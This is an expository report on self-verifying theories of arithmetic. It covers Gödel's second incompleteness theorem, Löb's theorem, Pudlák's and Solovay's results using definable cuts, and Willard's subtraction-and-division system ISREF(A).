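# Self-verifying theories of arithmetic: how weak systems prove their own consistency, and how much mathematics they keep

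## What it means for a theory to prove its own consistency, and why most cannot

A self-verifying theory is a consistent formal theory of arithmetic that proves a sentence expressing its own consistency. The theories of arithmetic that mathematicians normally use are not self-verifying because, by the second incompleteness theorem, which Kurt Gödel announced in 1931, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. Logicians have since built theories with less arithmetic that do prove their own consistency, mostly by not assuming that every number has a successor, or that every two numbers have a sum or a product.

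The wish for consistency proofs goes back to David Hilbert, who in 1921 proposed to settle the foundations of mathematics by writing classical mathematics out in axiomatic systems and then proving those systems consistent by "finitary" means, which in practice meant elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols (Zach 2005, *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*). He was worried about the infinite, since ordinary proofs refer freely to all numbers at once. His method was to eliminate the unbounded quantifiers ("for all numbers", "for some number") from a formal proof until no mention of infinite objects remained (Zach 2026, *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*). Gödel's theorem blocks the plan in its original form. Set theory can carry out all finitary reasoning, so if set theory does not prove its own consistency, neither does finitary reasoning. Proofs that arithmetic is consistent do exist,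 in set theory for instance, but they rest on stronger assumptions than the ones in doubt.

### Theories and the numbers they assume

A formal theory consists of a language with an exact grammar, a list of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving further sentences. The list may be infinite, but a mechanical test must be able to decide whether any given sentence is on it; logicians call such a theory axiomatisable. Its theorems are the sentences derivable from the axioms by these rules. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so a theory of arithmetic is consistent exactly when it does not prove a chosen absurdity, usually 0=1.

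Two theories serve as reference points. The smaller is Robinson arithmetic, or Q. Its language has symbols for zero, addition and multiplication, and a stroke for the successor, or next number, so that 0′ is 1 and 0′′ is 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* lists its seven axioms. Zero is not the successor of anything, different numbers have different successors, and every number except zero is a successor. The other four axioms define addition and multiplication: x+0=x, x+y′=(x+y)′, x×0=0 and x×y′=(x×y)+x. Q proves every correct sum with particular numbers, such as 2+2=4, but it does not prove some simple general laws, such as x+y=y+x. Peano arithmetic, or PA, adds induction, the principle that if a formula holds of 0, and holds of n+1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. PA has one induction axiom for each formula of its language,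 and it is the standard first-order theory of the whole numbers.

Both theories treat successor, addition and multiplication as total functions, meaning that they have a value for every input. This assumption is easy to miss because it is built into the notation. If "+" is a function symbol, logic alone proves that for all x and y there is a z with x+y=z. A theory that assumes less can instead use a relation, "x and y add up to z", and leave open whether such a z always exists. A theory *recognises* a function as total if it proves that the function always has a value. PA recognises many functions beyond its own symbols as total, including exponentiation, which Q does not recognise as total.

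A Σ1 sentence has the form "for some number, P", such as "some odd number is the sum of its proper divisors". A Π1 sentence has the form "for all numbers, P", such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". In both cases, a bounded search settles whether P holds of any particular number. Even Q can prove every true Σ1 sentence, because some number makes the sentence true and the check of that number can be written out as a proof in Q. Q can refute every false Π1 sentence in the same way, using a counterexample. But checking finitely many numbers is not enough to prove a true Π1 sentence, and a theory may fail to prove it.

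### How a sentence about numbers can express consistency

A theory of arithmetic has no words for formulas or proofs. Gödel's way round this was to give each formula and each proof a code number, so that facts about proofs become facts about numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through one such code. Each symbol first gets a number of its own: 1 for the zero symbol, 2 for the successor stroke, 5 for the equals sign, and so on. The formula 0=0 then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. To turn the sequence into a single number, take the primes in order and use the sequence as their exponents:

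2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430.

The formula 0=1, which the language writes as 0=0′, has one more symbol. Its sequence is 1, 5, 1, 2, and its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ × 7² = 119,070. Decoding is just as mechanical, since every number has only one factorisation into primes. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the expression 0′.

A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, so it can be coded the same way, with the codes of its formulas as exponents. Under this scheme, a proof whose only line was 0=0 would have the code 2²⁴³⁰, which has 732 digits. More compact schemes exist, and work on weak theories relies on them, but long proofs have large codes under any scheme.

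A proof coded as a number can be checked mechanically, by decoding it and seeing whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. So for a theory T that contains Q, there is a formula Prf(p, s), the *proof predicate*, which holds when p is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code s. For any particular numbers p and s, T proves Prf(p, s) if p codes such a proof, and proves its negation otherwise.

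Write ⌜A⌝ for the code of the sentence A, and □A for "there is a number p such that Prf(p, ⌜A⌝)". Then □A is a Σ1 sentence, and it expresses that A is provable in T. The consistency sentence is

Con(T) = ¬□(0=1),

that is, "no number p codes a proof of 0=1 from the axioms of T". Under the code above, this is the claim that no number stands in a certain arithmetical relation to 119,070. It is a Π1 sentence. If T is consistent, T proves of 0 that it is not the code of such a proof, and proves the same of 1, of 2, and of every later number one at a time. What Gödel's theorem denies to T is the single sentence that covers them all.

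### Sentences that refer to their own codes

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that is equivalent to a claim about its own code. By the diagonal lemma, for any formula A(x) with one free variable x, there is a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

*The Diagonalization Lemma* (Raatikainen, 2015) proves the lemma by substitution. Given a formula with one free variable, we replace the variable with the numeral for the formula's own code. This is a mechanical operation on codes, so T has a formula Sub(x, y) that holds when y is the code of the result of applying it to the formula with code x. Let B(x) be the formula "there is a y such that Sub(x, y) and A(y)", and let k be its code. Let D be B(k), which is "there is a y such that Sub(k, y) and A(y)". D is the result of applying the operation to the formula with code k, and T can prove that ⌜D⌝ is the only y for which Sub(k, y) holds.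 So T proves that D is equivalent to A(⌜D⌝).

The lemma guarantees only that T proves the two sides of the equivalence have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns against relying on the common description of such a D as a sentence that attributes the property A to itself. The proofs below need only the equivalence.

### The derivability conditions and the second incompleteness theorem

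Besides the diagonal lemma, the proof uses three properties of □, known as the Hilbert-Bernays-Löb derivability conditions. For all sentences A and B:

- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

Gödel had only sketched the argument for his second theorem. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof in 1939, with a clumsier list of conditions, and Martin Löb put the list into its present form in 1955. (Some authors number the last two the other way round.)

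PA meets all three, and the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explain why. For D1, if PA proves A, then the proof has a code n. PA proves that n codes a proof of A, and so proves that such a number exists. For D2, a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A becomes a proof of B when B is added as a last line by modus ponens (the rule that leads from A → B and A to B). PA can prove this for codes in general. D3 requires formalizing the argument for D1 within PA, which takes about a dozen pages of routine work.

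D2 and D3 depend on the existence of large numbers. The joined proof in D2 is longer than either of its parts, so its code is larger, and T must prove that this larger number exists whenever the two smaller ones do. D3 requires the code of a proof that a given number codes a proof, and this code is larger still. A theory that does not assume that larger numbers exist may not satisfy these conditions.

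To prove the theorem, let T be a theory that satisfies D1 to D3 and the diagonal lemma. Applying the lemma to "x is not the code of a provable sentence" gives a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ ¬□G. T then proves each of the following lines.

1. G → (□G → 0=1). By the choice of G, G implies ¬□G; and if □G is false, □G implies anything.
2. □(G → (□G → 0=1)). This is D1 applied to line 1.
3. □G → □(□G → 0=1). This follows from line 2 by D2.
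4. □G → (□□G → □(0=1)). This follows from line 3 by D2 once more.
5. □G → □□G. This is D3.
6. □G → □(0=1). Lines 4 and 5 together give it.
7. Con(T) → ¬□G. This is line 6 turned round, since Con(T) is ¬□(0=1).

Suppose T also proves Con(T). Then T proves ¬□G by line 7, so it proves G by the choice of G. By D1, T also proves □G. T therefore proves both □G and ¬□G, so it is inconsistent. Hence a consistent T that meets the conditions does not prove Con(T).

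Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, points out that beyond the three conditions, the argument needs only ordinary first-order reasoning and the sentence G. A theory with a standard logic and a standard consistency sentence can therefore be self-verifying only if one of these ingredients fails for it.

### Löb's theorem

Consistency is the mildest form of trust in a theory. A stronger form is the *reflection principle*, the schema □A → A for every sentence A, which means that if T proves A, then A. The diagonal lemma yields a sentence H that T proves equivalent to □H, whereas Gödel's G is equivalent to ¬□G. T therefore proves the instance □H → H, and in 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether it also proves H. Löb showed in 1955 that it does, by proving more generally that if T satisfies D1 to D3 and proves □A → A, then T proves A.

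For the proof, suppose T proves □A → A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ (□S → A). T then proves each of these lines.

1. □S → □(□S → A). The choice of S gives S → (□S → A); D1 puts a box in front of it, and D2 distributes the box.
2. □S → (□□S → □A). This is D2 applied to line 1.
3. □S → □A. Line 2 needs □□S, and D3 supplies it from □S.
4. □S → A. This joins line 3 to the assumption □A → A.
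5. S. Line 4 is the right-hand side of the equivalence that defines S.
6. □S. This is D1 applied to line 5.
7. A. Lines 4 and 6 give it by modus ponens.

The reasoning adapts Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. Replacing truth with provability turns the paradox into a theorem. By this theorem, Henkin's sentence H is provable, because T proves □H → H.

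Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is 0=1. Since T refutes 0=1, □(0=1) → 0=1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0=1), which is Con(T). If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0=1. Löb's theorem also limits reflection more generally, because T proves □A → A only when it already proves A.

### The sentence that asserts its own consistency

Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, calls a theory "self-justifying" if it can verify its own consistency, under some reasonable definition of consistency, and is in fact consistent. This report uses "self-verifying" in the same sense.

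The definition needs the second condition because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. So a theory's proof of its own consistency is not, by itself, evidence that the theory is consistent. A consistent theory can also prove that it is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so adding the negation ¬Con(PA) as an axiom gives a consistent theory. This new theory proves that PA is inconsistent, and hence that it is inconsistent itself.

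Any axiomatised theory α can be extended to satisfy condition (i) by adding one axiom, which states that there is no proof of 0=1 from the axioms of α together with that axiom itself. Willard credits this observation to the logician Stephen Kleene, by way of Hartley Rogers.

The diagonal lemma justifies the phrase "this very sentence". Let C(x) be the formula "no number codes a proof of 0=1 from the axioms of α plus the sentence with code x". Since a machine can check proofs from α plus any one given sentence, C(x) is an ordinary formula of arithmetic. The lemma gives a sentence K that is equivalent to C(⌜K⌝). Let α* be the theory α plus K. Then C(⌜K⌝) is Con(α*), and α* proves it because K is an axiom and is equivalent to C(⌜K⌝). The recipe does not require α to be strong, since, as Willard notes, the self-reference can be encoded for any axiomatised theory. It does not require α to be consistent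 either. If 0=1 is an axiom of α, the recipe still works, but the added axiom is false.

Kleene's sentence is an attempt to make a theory prove its own consistency in one step, by including itself among the axioms whose consistency it asserts. The more familiar step of adding Con(PA) to PA is safe if the axioms of PA are true, but the new theory proves the consistency of PA and not its own. One can then add a statement that the new theory is consistent, do the same for the next theory, and so on. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* follows this process for set theory through infinitely many stages. Even the union of the first infinite series of stages does not prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

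With PA as the starting theory, the move fails, and Löb's theorem shows exactly how. Let □ stand for provability in PA, and let K be Kleene's sentence for PA. To derive 0=1 from PA plus K is the same as to derive "K implies 0=1" from PA alone, which is the same as to derive ¬K from PA alone. PA can prove this equivalence, so the defining property of K becomes:

1. PA proves K ↔ ¬□¬K.
2. PA therefore proves □¬K → ¬K, by turning round the left-to-right half of line 1.
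3. PA therefore proves ¬K, by Löb's theorem with ¬K in the place of A.

PA refutes K, so PA together with K is inconsistent. Rewording the axiom is unlikely to help. In 1960 Solomon Feferman proved a version of the second incompleteness theorem: no consistent extension of PA proves its own consistency, provided a Σ1 formula describes its axioms and the consistency sentence has the standard form.

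K is true exactly when α plus K is consistent, so its truth depends on what α can prove. PA is strong enough to carry out Löb's argument, which refutes K, so PA plus K is inconsistent and K is false. If α is too weak to refute K, then K is true, and adding it to α produces a theory that meets both of Willard's conditions.

It is less clear how weak the theory has to be. Removing induction is not enough. The proof above does not apply to Q, which has no induction, because Q does not prove line 7 of Gödel's argument. But Pavel Pudlák showed by another method that no consistent extension of Q proves its own consistency, in the ordinary sense of "proof". (The Stanford Encyclopedia records some dispute about whether a sentence in a theory as weak as Q still expresses consistency at all.) Removing multiplication from the language entirely takes away too much. The theory of addition alone, Presburger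 arithmetic, is consistent, and a mechanical procedure decides each of its sentences, but it lacks the formulas needed to code proofs, so it has no consistency sentence of the required kind to prove. A self-verifying theory has to keep enough arithmetic to express facts about its own proofs, but lose whatever would let it refute Kleene's sentence, so that the sentence can be added safely.

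## Why a theory that knows every number has a successor is blocked

Robinson arithmetic, Q, has no induction axioms, so it proves few general laws. Ferreira and Ferreira, in *Interpretability in Robinson's Q*, describe a model of Q in which addition is not associative. The model consists of the ordinary numbers and two infinite ones, a and b, each of which is its own successor. Adding an ordinary number to the right of a or b leaves it unchanged, anything plus a is b, and anything plus b is a. With a suitable multiplication all seven axioms hold, but (0+a)+a is b while 0+(a+a) is a. A theory this weak seems unable to reason about proofs, so one might expect Gödel's argument to fail for it and Kleene's sentence to be safe to add.

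Pudlák showed in 1985 that this expectation is wrong. He found, inside Q, a smaller collection of numbers on which a much better-behaved theory holds, and applied Gödel's theorem there, without proving that Q itself satisfies the derivability conditions. His construction needs no induction, but it requires every number to have a successor. By contrast, Baez (2011), in *Weak Systems of Arithmetic*, quotes Andrew Boucher's description of a theory F that keeps full induction but does not assume that successors exist. According to Boucher, F proves its own consistency.

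### Definable cuts

A *definable cut* of a theory T is a formula J(x) for which T proves three things: J holds of 0; if J holds of x, it holds of x+1; and if J holds of x, it holds of every smaller number. (The "cut rule" of proof theory is unrelated.) T then proves each of J(0), J(1), J(2) and so on. With induction for J, T could also prove that J holds of every number. Without it, T may prove the three clauses without deciding whether J holds of every number.

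The third clause is easy to satisfy, because if a formula I satisfies only the first two, then the formula "I holds of every number up to x" satisfies all three.

Suppose T proves every axiom of another theory S after "for all numbers" is replaced by "for all numbers in J" and "for some number" by "for some number in J", where J is a cut. Then T *interprets* S on J. This can happen even if T cannot prove some of S's axioms for all numbers. Any proof in S becomes a proof in T about the numbers in J, so a contradiction in S would produce one in T.

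### Shortening a cut

A cut is closed under successor, but the sum of two numbers in it may lie outside it. In unpublished work, Robert Solovay showed how to turn any cut into a smaller one that is also closed under addition.

The method relies on the associative and commutative laws for addition and multiplication, the distributive law, and the rule that x ≤ y exactly when x+z=y for some z. Q does not prove these laws, and Ferreira and Ferreira write Q⁺ for Q with them added. Edward Nelson showed in his 1986 book *Predicative Arithmetic* that Q interprets Q⁺. His argument is ad hoc and takes a little over six pages, but the rest of the construction is systematic.

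Let J be a cut in a theory that contains Q⁺, and let J₁ be the collection of numbers x such that y+x is in J for every y in J.

- J₁ contains 0, since y+0=y.
- J₁ is closed under successor. If x is in J₁ and y is in J, then y+x is in J, so its successor is too, and that successor is y+(x+1).
- J₁ is closed downward. If w ≤ x, then y+w ≤ y+x, and J contains every number below a member.
- J₁ is part of J. Take y=0 and use 0+x=x.
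- J₁ is closed under addition. If x and z are in J₁ and y is in J, then y+x is in J, so (y+x)+z is in J, and by associativity this is y+(x+z).

The same idea gives closure under multiplication. Let J₂ be the collection of numbers x for which y·x is in J₁ for every y in J₁. J₂ is closed under successor because y·(x+1)=y·x+y and J₁ is closed under addition. It is closed under addition by the distributive law, and under multiplication by the associative law, since y·(x·z)=(y·x)·z.

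The second bullet uses the Successor Axiom to show that y+(x+1) exists, as the successor of y+x. Each new cut inherits closure under successor from the one before. The first cut, which may be the collection of all numbers, is closed under successor only because every number has a successor.

Formalizing syntax requires a still shorter cut. Substituting a term for a variable throughout a formula can produce a formula whose length is roughly the product of the two lengths. A theory of syntax therefore needs, for any x and y, a number with |x|·|y| digits, where |x| is the number of binary digits of x. Multiplication is not enough, because x·y has only about |x|+|y| digits. The third cut consists of every x such that, for each y in the second cut, the second cut also contains a number with |x|·|y| digits. On this third cut, the function that takes x to x raised to the power |x| is total. Logicians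 write Ω₁ for the statement that this function is total, and Ω₂, Ω₃ and so on for similar statements about faster-growing functions. For each of these statements, shortening the cut further gives one on which it holds.

The method does not work for exponentiation. Each closure proof above used an associative law, but exponentiation is not associative, since (yˣ)ᶻ is y to the power x·z, not y to the power xᶻ. No other method can work either, because Alex Wilkie proved that Q does not interpret the totality of exponentiation.

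### Recovering some induction

A cut can also restore part of the induction that Q lacks. Let P be a *bounded* formula, one whose quantifiers only range up to a stated limit, and let I(x) be induction for P up to x, the statement that if P(0) holds and P passes from each number below x to the next, then P(x) holds. I(0) is trivial. Suppose I(x) holds, and suppose P(0) holds and P passes from each number below x+1 to the next. Then P(x) holds by I(x), and so P(x+1) holds. I is therefore closed under successor, and the theory proves this without using induction. There is a cut inside I closed under addition and multiplication, and induction for P is valid on that cut. The same construction handles any finite list of bounded formulas by joining their conditions into one.

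This is enough because Q interprets S¹₂, a theory Samuel Buss introduced in 1986, on a definable cut. The functions of S¹₂ correspond to polynomial-time computation, which covers the routine manipulation of formulas and proofs. The derivability conditions hold in S¹₂, and *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson* (Visser, 2026) describes it as a theory in which one can repeat Gödel's reasoning in a completely natural way. S¹₂ also follows from finitely many axioms, so a single cut can satisfy all of them.

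### Pudlák's theorem

Pudlák's theorem states that no consistent axiomatisable theory containing Q proves that there is no Hilbert-style proof of 0=1 from its own axioms. Hilbert-style proofs are ordinary proofs, in which a lemma that has been proved can be used again by modus ponens. To see why the theorem holds, suppose that T is an axiomatisable theory that contains Q and proves Con(T).

1. There is a cut J on which T proves the axioms of S¹₂.
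2. T also proves Con(T) on J. If no number at all codes a proof of 0=1, then no number in J does. The check that a number codes a proof is a bounded search, and it has the same outcome whether the search takes place among all numbers or only in J.
3. Let W be the theory S¹₂ plus the axiom Con(T). By steps 1 and 2, T interprets W on J.
4. W proves Con(W). A proof of 0=1 in W would translate, line by line, into a proof of a contradiction in T, and W is strong enough to prove that this translation always works. Since W has Con(T) as an axiom, it can conclude that no such proof exists.
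5. W contains S¹₂, so it meets the derivability conditions, and by Gödel's second theorem W is inconsistent.
6. T interprets W, so T is inconsistent.

The derivability conditions may fail for T, but the argument does not depend on their holding there. Pakhomov's idea is that if Gödel's theorem failed for T, it would also fail for another theory that is interpretable in T. The conditions do hold for that other theory, so the theorem cannot fail for it.

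The argument also works under weaker assumptions. If T proves only that no proof of 0=1 lies in some particular cut I, we can choose J inside I, and steps 2 to 6 still hold. T also does not have to be a theory of arithmetic. Visser states that any axiomatisable theory U that interprets Q plus Con(U) is inconsistent. This version covers set theories, whose languages have no symbols for addition or multiplication.

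The standard textbook, by Petr Hájek and Pudlák, gives a proof of step 1 that Visser considers incomplete, though the theorem itself is not in doubt. Visser describes Rachel Sterken's master's thesis as an almost gap-free account, and Pudlák's list of corrections refers readers to a proof by Visser.

Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson had already shown in 1976, by a different method, that Q does not prove its own consistency. They considered a toy theory with two sentences, a falsehood ⊥ and the sentence ⊥→⊥. Its only axiom is ⊥→⊥ and its only rule is modus ponens, so it does not prove ⊥. They compared it with PA⁻, a theory that has the usual algebraic laws for addition, multiplication and order but no induction, and constructed a model of PA⁻ in which some number codes a proof of ⊥ in the toy theory. That proof begins with an endless run of ⊥→⊥ and ends with a run of ⊥ that has no first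 member. Every ⊥ follows from an earlier ⊥ and the axiom, so every line is justified. Induction would rule out such a sequence because it implies that there is a first ⊥. Since PA⁻ has this model, it does not prove the consistency of the toy theory, and no theory contained in PA⁻ proves the consistency of any theory that includes the toy theory.

This result depends on how sequences are coded as numbers, and it applies only to theories whose theorems are all true in the model. An extra axiom, such as Kleene's sentence, may be false in the model. But Pudlák's theorem applies to every consistent axiomatisable extension of Q, so it rules out Kleene's construction for all of them.

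The logician Georg Kreisel denied that a theorem like Bezboruah and Shepherdson's had any significance. He held that a sentence does not express consistency in a theory that fails to prove simple facts about proofs. Bezboruah and Shepherdson accepted in print that their result had no philosophical interest, but Visser thinks they conceded too much. The sentence can take its meaning from the ordinary numbers, and we can then sensibly ask whether a weak theory proves it, much as mathematicians ask whether a theorem proved with the axiom of choice has a proof without it. Kreisel's objection seems even weaker against Pudlák's argument, because the contradiction there arises in W, where the provability predicate has the properties Kreisel demanded.

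### Exponentiation does not prove the consistency of Q

Q cannot prove its own consistency, and Wilkie and Jeff Paris showed that even elementary arithmetic, EA, cannot prove Con(Q). EA consists of IΔ₀, which is Q⁺ with induction for bounded formulas, plus the statement that exponentiation is total. It can prove a great deal of number theory.

EA cannot prove Con(Q), and the argument uses cuts. A proof in EA can use the totality of exponentiation only a limited number of times. So, by a result that Baez quotes from Chris Pollett, if EA proves "for all x, P(x)" with P bounded, then IΔ₀ proves P(x) for every x for which the tower 2^(2^(...^(2^x))) exists, with some fixed number k of twos. If EA proved Con(Q), IΔ₀ would therefore prove that no x with such a tower codes a proof of 0=1 from Q. In IΔ₀ with enough of the Ω statements, the numbers with such a tower form a cut that satisfies Q. Since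 Q interprets IΔ₀ with any of the Ω statements, Q would then interpret Q plus Con(Q). By Pudlák's theorem, this would make Q inconsistent, but Q is consistent.

According to Willard, adding to IΔ₀ the statement that superexponentiation (the function that takes x to a tower of x twos) is total gives a theory that does prove the consistency of IΔ₀. For theories between these two, he reports a result of Wilkie and Paris that IΔ₀ with Ω₁ proves that its own consistency, the consistency of IΔ₀, and the consistency of IΔ₀ with any Ωₙ are equivalent. So removing fast-growing functions from a theory one after another, while keeping addition and multiplication total, brings it no closer to proving its own consistency.

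### Solovay's extension to successor alone

Solovay found that it does not help either to drop Q's assumption that addition and multiplication are total, replace those two functions with relations, and keep only successor as a total function. He told Willard the theorem privately in 1994 and never published a precise proof. The fullest account, in the first appendix of Willard's 2001 paper, is abbreviated.

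That appendix states the theorem in terms of Π1⁻ sentences. These have the form "for all numbers, P", where P is bounded and uses subtraction, division and other functions whose values never exceed their largest input. The hypotheses on a theory α are:

- α proves that every number has a successor;
- α proves every Π1⁻ sentence that PA proves;
- a bounded formula in subtraction, division and the other non-growing functions expresses that p codes a Hilbert-style proof from α of the sentence with code s;
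- α is consistent.

The coding must also be compact, so that a proof is a string of symbols read as the digits of a number. Under these conditions, α does not prove its own consistency, stated as "no number codes a Hilbert-style proof of 0=1 from α." Willard adds that the third hypothesis is unnecessary and that some finite set of Π1⁻ theorems can replace the second.

Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, gives a version that is easier to compare with Q. The theory has the Successor Axiom and proves that 0 is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors. It treats addition and multiplication as relations that satisfy the usual identity, associative, commutative and distributive laws. These hypotheses do not require every sum or product to exist.

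The proof shortens cuts again, this time starting from the collection of all numbers. The first cut consists of the numbers v for which u+v exists for every u. (In the language of subtraction, for every u there is a z with v=z−u.) In Q the cut contains every number, but here it may not. If u+v always exists, then so does its successor, u+(v+1), so the cut is closed under successor. It is also closed under addition, because if v and w are in the cut, then u+v exists for every u, and so does (u+v)+w. Addition is therefore total on the cut, although the theory does not include this as an assumption. The second cut does the same for multiplication, and the third supplies the products of lengths that syntax requires.

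Willard's account then considers only proofs whose codes lie in the third cut. A sentence is *cut-provable* in α if it has such a proof. Cut-provability satisfies D1 because the cut contains every particular number. It satisfies D2 and D3 because the cut also contains the codes of the longer proofs these conditions require. By Gödel's argument, α does not prove the statement that 0=1 is not cut-provable. That statement would follow from Con(α), so α does not prove Con(α) either.

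In this proof, the number 1 belongs to the first cut if and only if u+1 exists for every u, which is the Successor Axiom. If there were a largest number, its sum with 1 would not exist, so the first cut would contain only 0 and there would be nothing left to shorten.

The original proof remained private, but other work supports the same conclusion. Pakhomov also states that Pudlák's theorem extends to theories without function symbols that prove successor total, and he gives the same reason, that shortening cuts requires successor to be total. Willard lists closely related published theorems by Pudlák, by Buss and Aleksandar Ignjatović, and by Vítězslav Švejdar. *A Remark on a Relational Version of Robinson's Arithmetic Q* shows, without shortening cuts, that Hájek's weaker version of Q, which has relations in place of functions, interprets Q itself.

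### The step that fails without the Successor Axiom

A common explanation of how self-verifying theories escape Gödel's theorem does not fit those theories. According to this explanation, they can describe provability but cannot carry out diagonalisation, which supposedly requires multiplication to be total.

The consistency axiom that Willard adds to his theories itself comes from diagonalisation. He substitutes the code of a formula into that same formula, and the result is Kleene's sentence for his other axioms.

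Although Willard performs this construction from outside the theory, the theory itself can prove the equivalences that Gödel's argument uses, so the explanation can't be defended by supposing that it fails to prove them. Applying substitution to a particular formula gives a specific number, and Willard points out that the Π1⁻ theorems of PA are enough to prove which number it is. From this his theories derive the equivalence between Gödel's sentence G and ¬□G.

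The theory R is weaker than Q. Apart from some basic facts about order, its axioms state only facts about particular numbers, such as individual sums and products. Pakhomov notes that R still proves the diagonal lemma. But Pudlák's method does not extend to R, because, as Visser observes, R interprets R plus Con(R) if the consistency sentence has a suitable form. Both R and the theories that Pudlák's method covers have the diagonal lemma, so lacking it cannot be what lets a theory escape the method.

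Willard's appendix includes a version of Gödel's theorem that does not mention successor. It says that if a consistent theory proves the Π1⁻ theorems of PA, and its provability predicate meets the derivability conditions D1 to D3, then the theory does not prove its own consistency. A self-verifying theory that proves those theorems must therefore violate at least one of the three conditions. D1 probably holds, because it concerns only proofs that actually exist. The codes of these proofs are particular numbers, and a theory can prove that each particular number exists without proving that every number has a successor.

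D2 and D3, by contrast, both need the codes of longer proofs to exist. Gödel's argument uses them to get from □G to □(0=1). If there is a largest number and the code of a proof of G is close to it, the longer proofs these steps require have no codes.

Let T be a self-verifying theory that satisfies D1 and proves G ↔ ¬□G. T does not prove G, since otherwise it would prove □G by D1 and ¬□G by the equivalence. So T has a model in which G is false and some number p is the code of a proof of G. Con(T) also holds in this model, because it is a theorem of T, so the proof of 0=1 that Gödel's argument would build from p has no code there. PA has no model of this kind, because it proves that its own Gödel sentence is equivalent to Con(PA).

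If the Successor Axiom is restored and the ordinary laws are in place, the shortened cuts again have enough room for proofs, and the argument works for the proofs inside them. A theory that keeps those laws and proves its own Hilbert-style consistency must therefore leave open whether there is a largest number.

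## Willard's first construction: subtraction and division in place of addition and multiplication

Willard, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Albany, conceived his first self-verifying theory in 1992 and published it in 1993. The easiest version to analyse is ISREF(A), from his 2001 paper. It proves that no Hilbert-style proof derives 0=1 from its own axioms, and it does not assume that every number has a successor. The A stands for an ordinary theory, such as PA, from which ISREF(A) takes theorems.

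ISREF(A) replaces addition and multiplication with operations whose results are never larger than their largest input. If the inputs are between 0 and 50, so are the results. The numbers from 0 to 50 therefore form a small number system of their own, and the consistency proof works by testing the theorems of ISREF(A) in systems of this kind.

### Functions that never exceed their largest input

The language of ISREF(A) has seven function symbols:

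- subtraction, x−y, which is 0 when y is larger than x;
- division, x/y, rounded down to a whole number, with x/0=x;
- the predecessor of x, which is x−1, or 0 when x is 0;
- the maximum of x and y;
- the logarithm of x, here the number of binary digits of x;
- the y-th root of x, rounded down, which is x when y is 0;
- Count(x, j), the number of 1s among the last j binary digits of x.

The choice of functions is partly arbitrary, since any others that never exceed their largest input can be included, as long as finitely many Π1⁻ axioms define them. Subtraction and division replace addition and multiplication, while Count helps with coding. The j-th binary digit of x from the right is Count(x, j)−Count(x, j−1), so numbers can encode strings of binary digits within the theory.

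The sentence "x plus y equals z" becomes "z−x=y and x≤z". (The second clause matters only when y is 0, because z−x is also 0 whenever z is smaller than x.) For "x times y equals z", Willard (2013), in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, gives a formula with two parts:

- if x or y is 0, then z=0;
- if neither is 0, then z/x=y and (z−1)/x<y.

For 6 × 7 = 42, the conditions z/x = y and (z−1)/x < y both hold, since 42/6 is 7 and 41/6 rounds down to 6. For the false equation 6 × 7 = 43, the first condition still holds, since 43/6 also rounds down to 7, but the second fails because 42/6 is not less than 7, so the formula fails. The first condition alone holds for every z from 42 to 47, and only the smallest of these, 42, also satisfies the second.

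General laws can also be stated naturally in this language. The commutative law of multiplication becomes "for all x, y and z, x times y equals z if and only if y times x equals z". This is a Π1⁻ sentence, and it does not imply that any product exists. The law is true in the number system {0,…,50}, where 6 times 7 is 42 in either order and 7 times 8 has no value in either order. Divisibility is also easy to express, since a positive number d divides a positive number n exactly when n/d is greater than (n−1)/d. The conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes becomes "for every even n above 2 there is a p up to n such that p and n−p are both prime".

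But the claim that every two numbers have a product is not a Π1⁻ sentence. It has the form "for all x and y there is a z", and nothing in the language bounds z in terms of x and y. The claim that every number has a successor is not Π1⁻ for the same reason.

### The axioms of ISREF(A)

The axioms fall into four groups.

**Constants.** Q names the number 2 by applying successor twice to zero. ISREF(A) cannot do this, so it has a separate constant for each ordinary number. The axioms for these constants state that 1≠0 and, for each particular n above 0, that the predecessor of n is n−1, that 2n−n=n, and that (2n+1)−n−1=n. The theory can thus prove that each ordinary number exists without assuming in general that numbers continue forever.

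The basic axioms are a finite list giving the usual laws of equality and order and the rules for computing the seven functions. Willard prints one such list, with thirty axioms. Unlike the rules for Q, which work upwards from x+y to x+y′, these work downwards: x−0=x, and for y other than 0, x−y is the predecessor of x−(y−1). So 5−2 is the predecessor of 5−1, which is the predecessor of 5, giving 3. Together with the axioms for constants, these rules prove every true equation stating the value of one of the functions at particular numbers. The theory can then prove every true bounded sentence.

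**The importing schema.** For each Π1⁻ sentence Φ there is an axiom:

for every y, if y codes a proof of Φ in A, then Φ.

Since A has symbols for addition and multiplication, the axiom refers to a translation of Φ into the language of A. Suppose A proves Φ, and k is the code of the proof. ISREF(A) has a constant for k, and it proves that k codes a proof of Φ in A, because this is a true bounded sentence. The axiom then yields Φ. ISREF(A) therefore proves every Π1⁻ theorem of A, including the ordinary laws of addition and multiplication when these are stated as relations.

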